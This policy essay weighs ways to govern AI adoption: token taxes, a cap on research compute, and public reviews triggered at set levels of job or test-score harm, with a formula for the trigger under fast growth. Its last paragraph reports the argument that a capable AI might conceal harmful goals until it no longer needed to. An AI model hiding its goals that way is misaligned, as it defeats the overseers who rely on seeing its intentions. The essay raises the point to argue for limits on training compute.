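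A firm could avoid a tax at the point of sale by running a freely available model on its own computers. The right rate would also be hard to maintain, because the price of a token falls about 98% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 surcharge adds 10% to the price. A year later the same tokens would cost 20 cents, and the surcharge would multiply their price by six. A percentage surcharge would avoid this, but it would raise less and less money for the same amount of work.

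The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, called for a collective decision on the pace of AI development. Such a decision also needs a quantity to cap or review, and one candidate is the share of a company's computing power that goes to research. Kokotajlo suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and allowing 20% for research and development.

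Limiting research to 20% of a company's chips would direct more AI towards the public, but it would not limit the pace of AI research. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses half of them for research. The rule would cut its research chips from 500,000 to 200,000. If the company later grew to 3 million chips, it could use 600,000 for research, more than before the rule. To hold the pace down, governments would also have to limit the total number of research chips.

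### A review that starts at a set level

A government that is unsure whether AI adoption is doing harm could begin by measuring adoption and setting a level that triggers a public review. It would impose a cap only if the review found harm that milder measures could not fix. Until then, people and firms could use AI as they liked.

For jobs, the government could track employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, it was already 19% below that of their peers. A law could require a review if the gap reached 25%. An independent body would have six months to find out how much of the gap AI had caused and recommend a response, such as a hiring subsidy, a token tax, a cap or nothing. The legislature would then have to vote on the recommendation. A school district could set up the same process for when students'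 scores on supervised writing fell by a set amount.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed agreeing in advance on triggers for slowing or pausing AI development, such as unemployment above 25%. People who fear AI and expect it to be that disruptive could agree on such a trigger with people who doubt it, because the doubters do not expect the trigger to be reached. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, liked the idea in theory but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because people had crossed earlier red lines with hardly any thought.

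His doubt is a good reason for the trigger to start a review and a vote, which would burden legislators much less than a pause would. They could still repeal the law, but they would have to do so openly. A trigger of 25% unemployment is also too high for a review of jobs, because millions of people would have lost work before anyone had to discuss the losses.

Individual firms would have little reason to lie in their answers, because one firm's answers barely affect a national average and would not noticeably delay a review. If a few large AI companies supplied most of the data, they would have more to gain from lying, so payroll records and a statistical agency's own surveys would be safer sources. If the review led to a cap, firms would have a stronger reason to cheat, and the government would need to cap a quantity it could audit.

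Rapid change is a more serious test. Suppose a country wants time to act before AI does 40% of the tasks in some occupation, and needs 18 months to hold a review and pass a law. Let L be the level it wants to stay below, T the time it needs and d the time in which AI's share doubles. The trigger should be no higher than:

Trigger = L/2^(T/d)

If the share doubles every two years, the review can wait until AI does about 24% of the tasks. If it doubles every six months, the review must start at 5%, when there may be little evidence of harm to examine, which is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma. Cutting the review time T to six months would raise the 5% trigger to 20%.

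Legislators could also agree in advance that adoption may not rise during a review, much as the Edwards Aquifer's rules automatically cut pumping when the springs run low. But this temporary hold would impose a cap before anyone had established harm, so it would suit only a quantity that officials can already measure and should end on a fixed date. If there is no such quantity, the government could instead freeze its own purchases of AI for the work under review.

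Even a fast review would not prevent harm that nobody can see until it is too late to reverse. Kokotajlo argued that a capable AI with harmful goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. Employment figures and test scores would not reveal those goals. Anyone who takes this danger seriously has to support a limit on something that comes before the harm, such as training compute, and accept that the limit may prove unnecessary.
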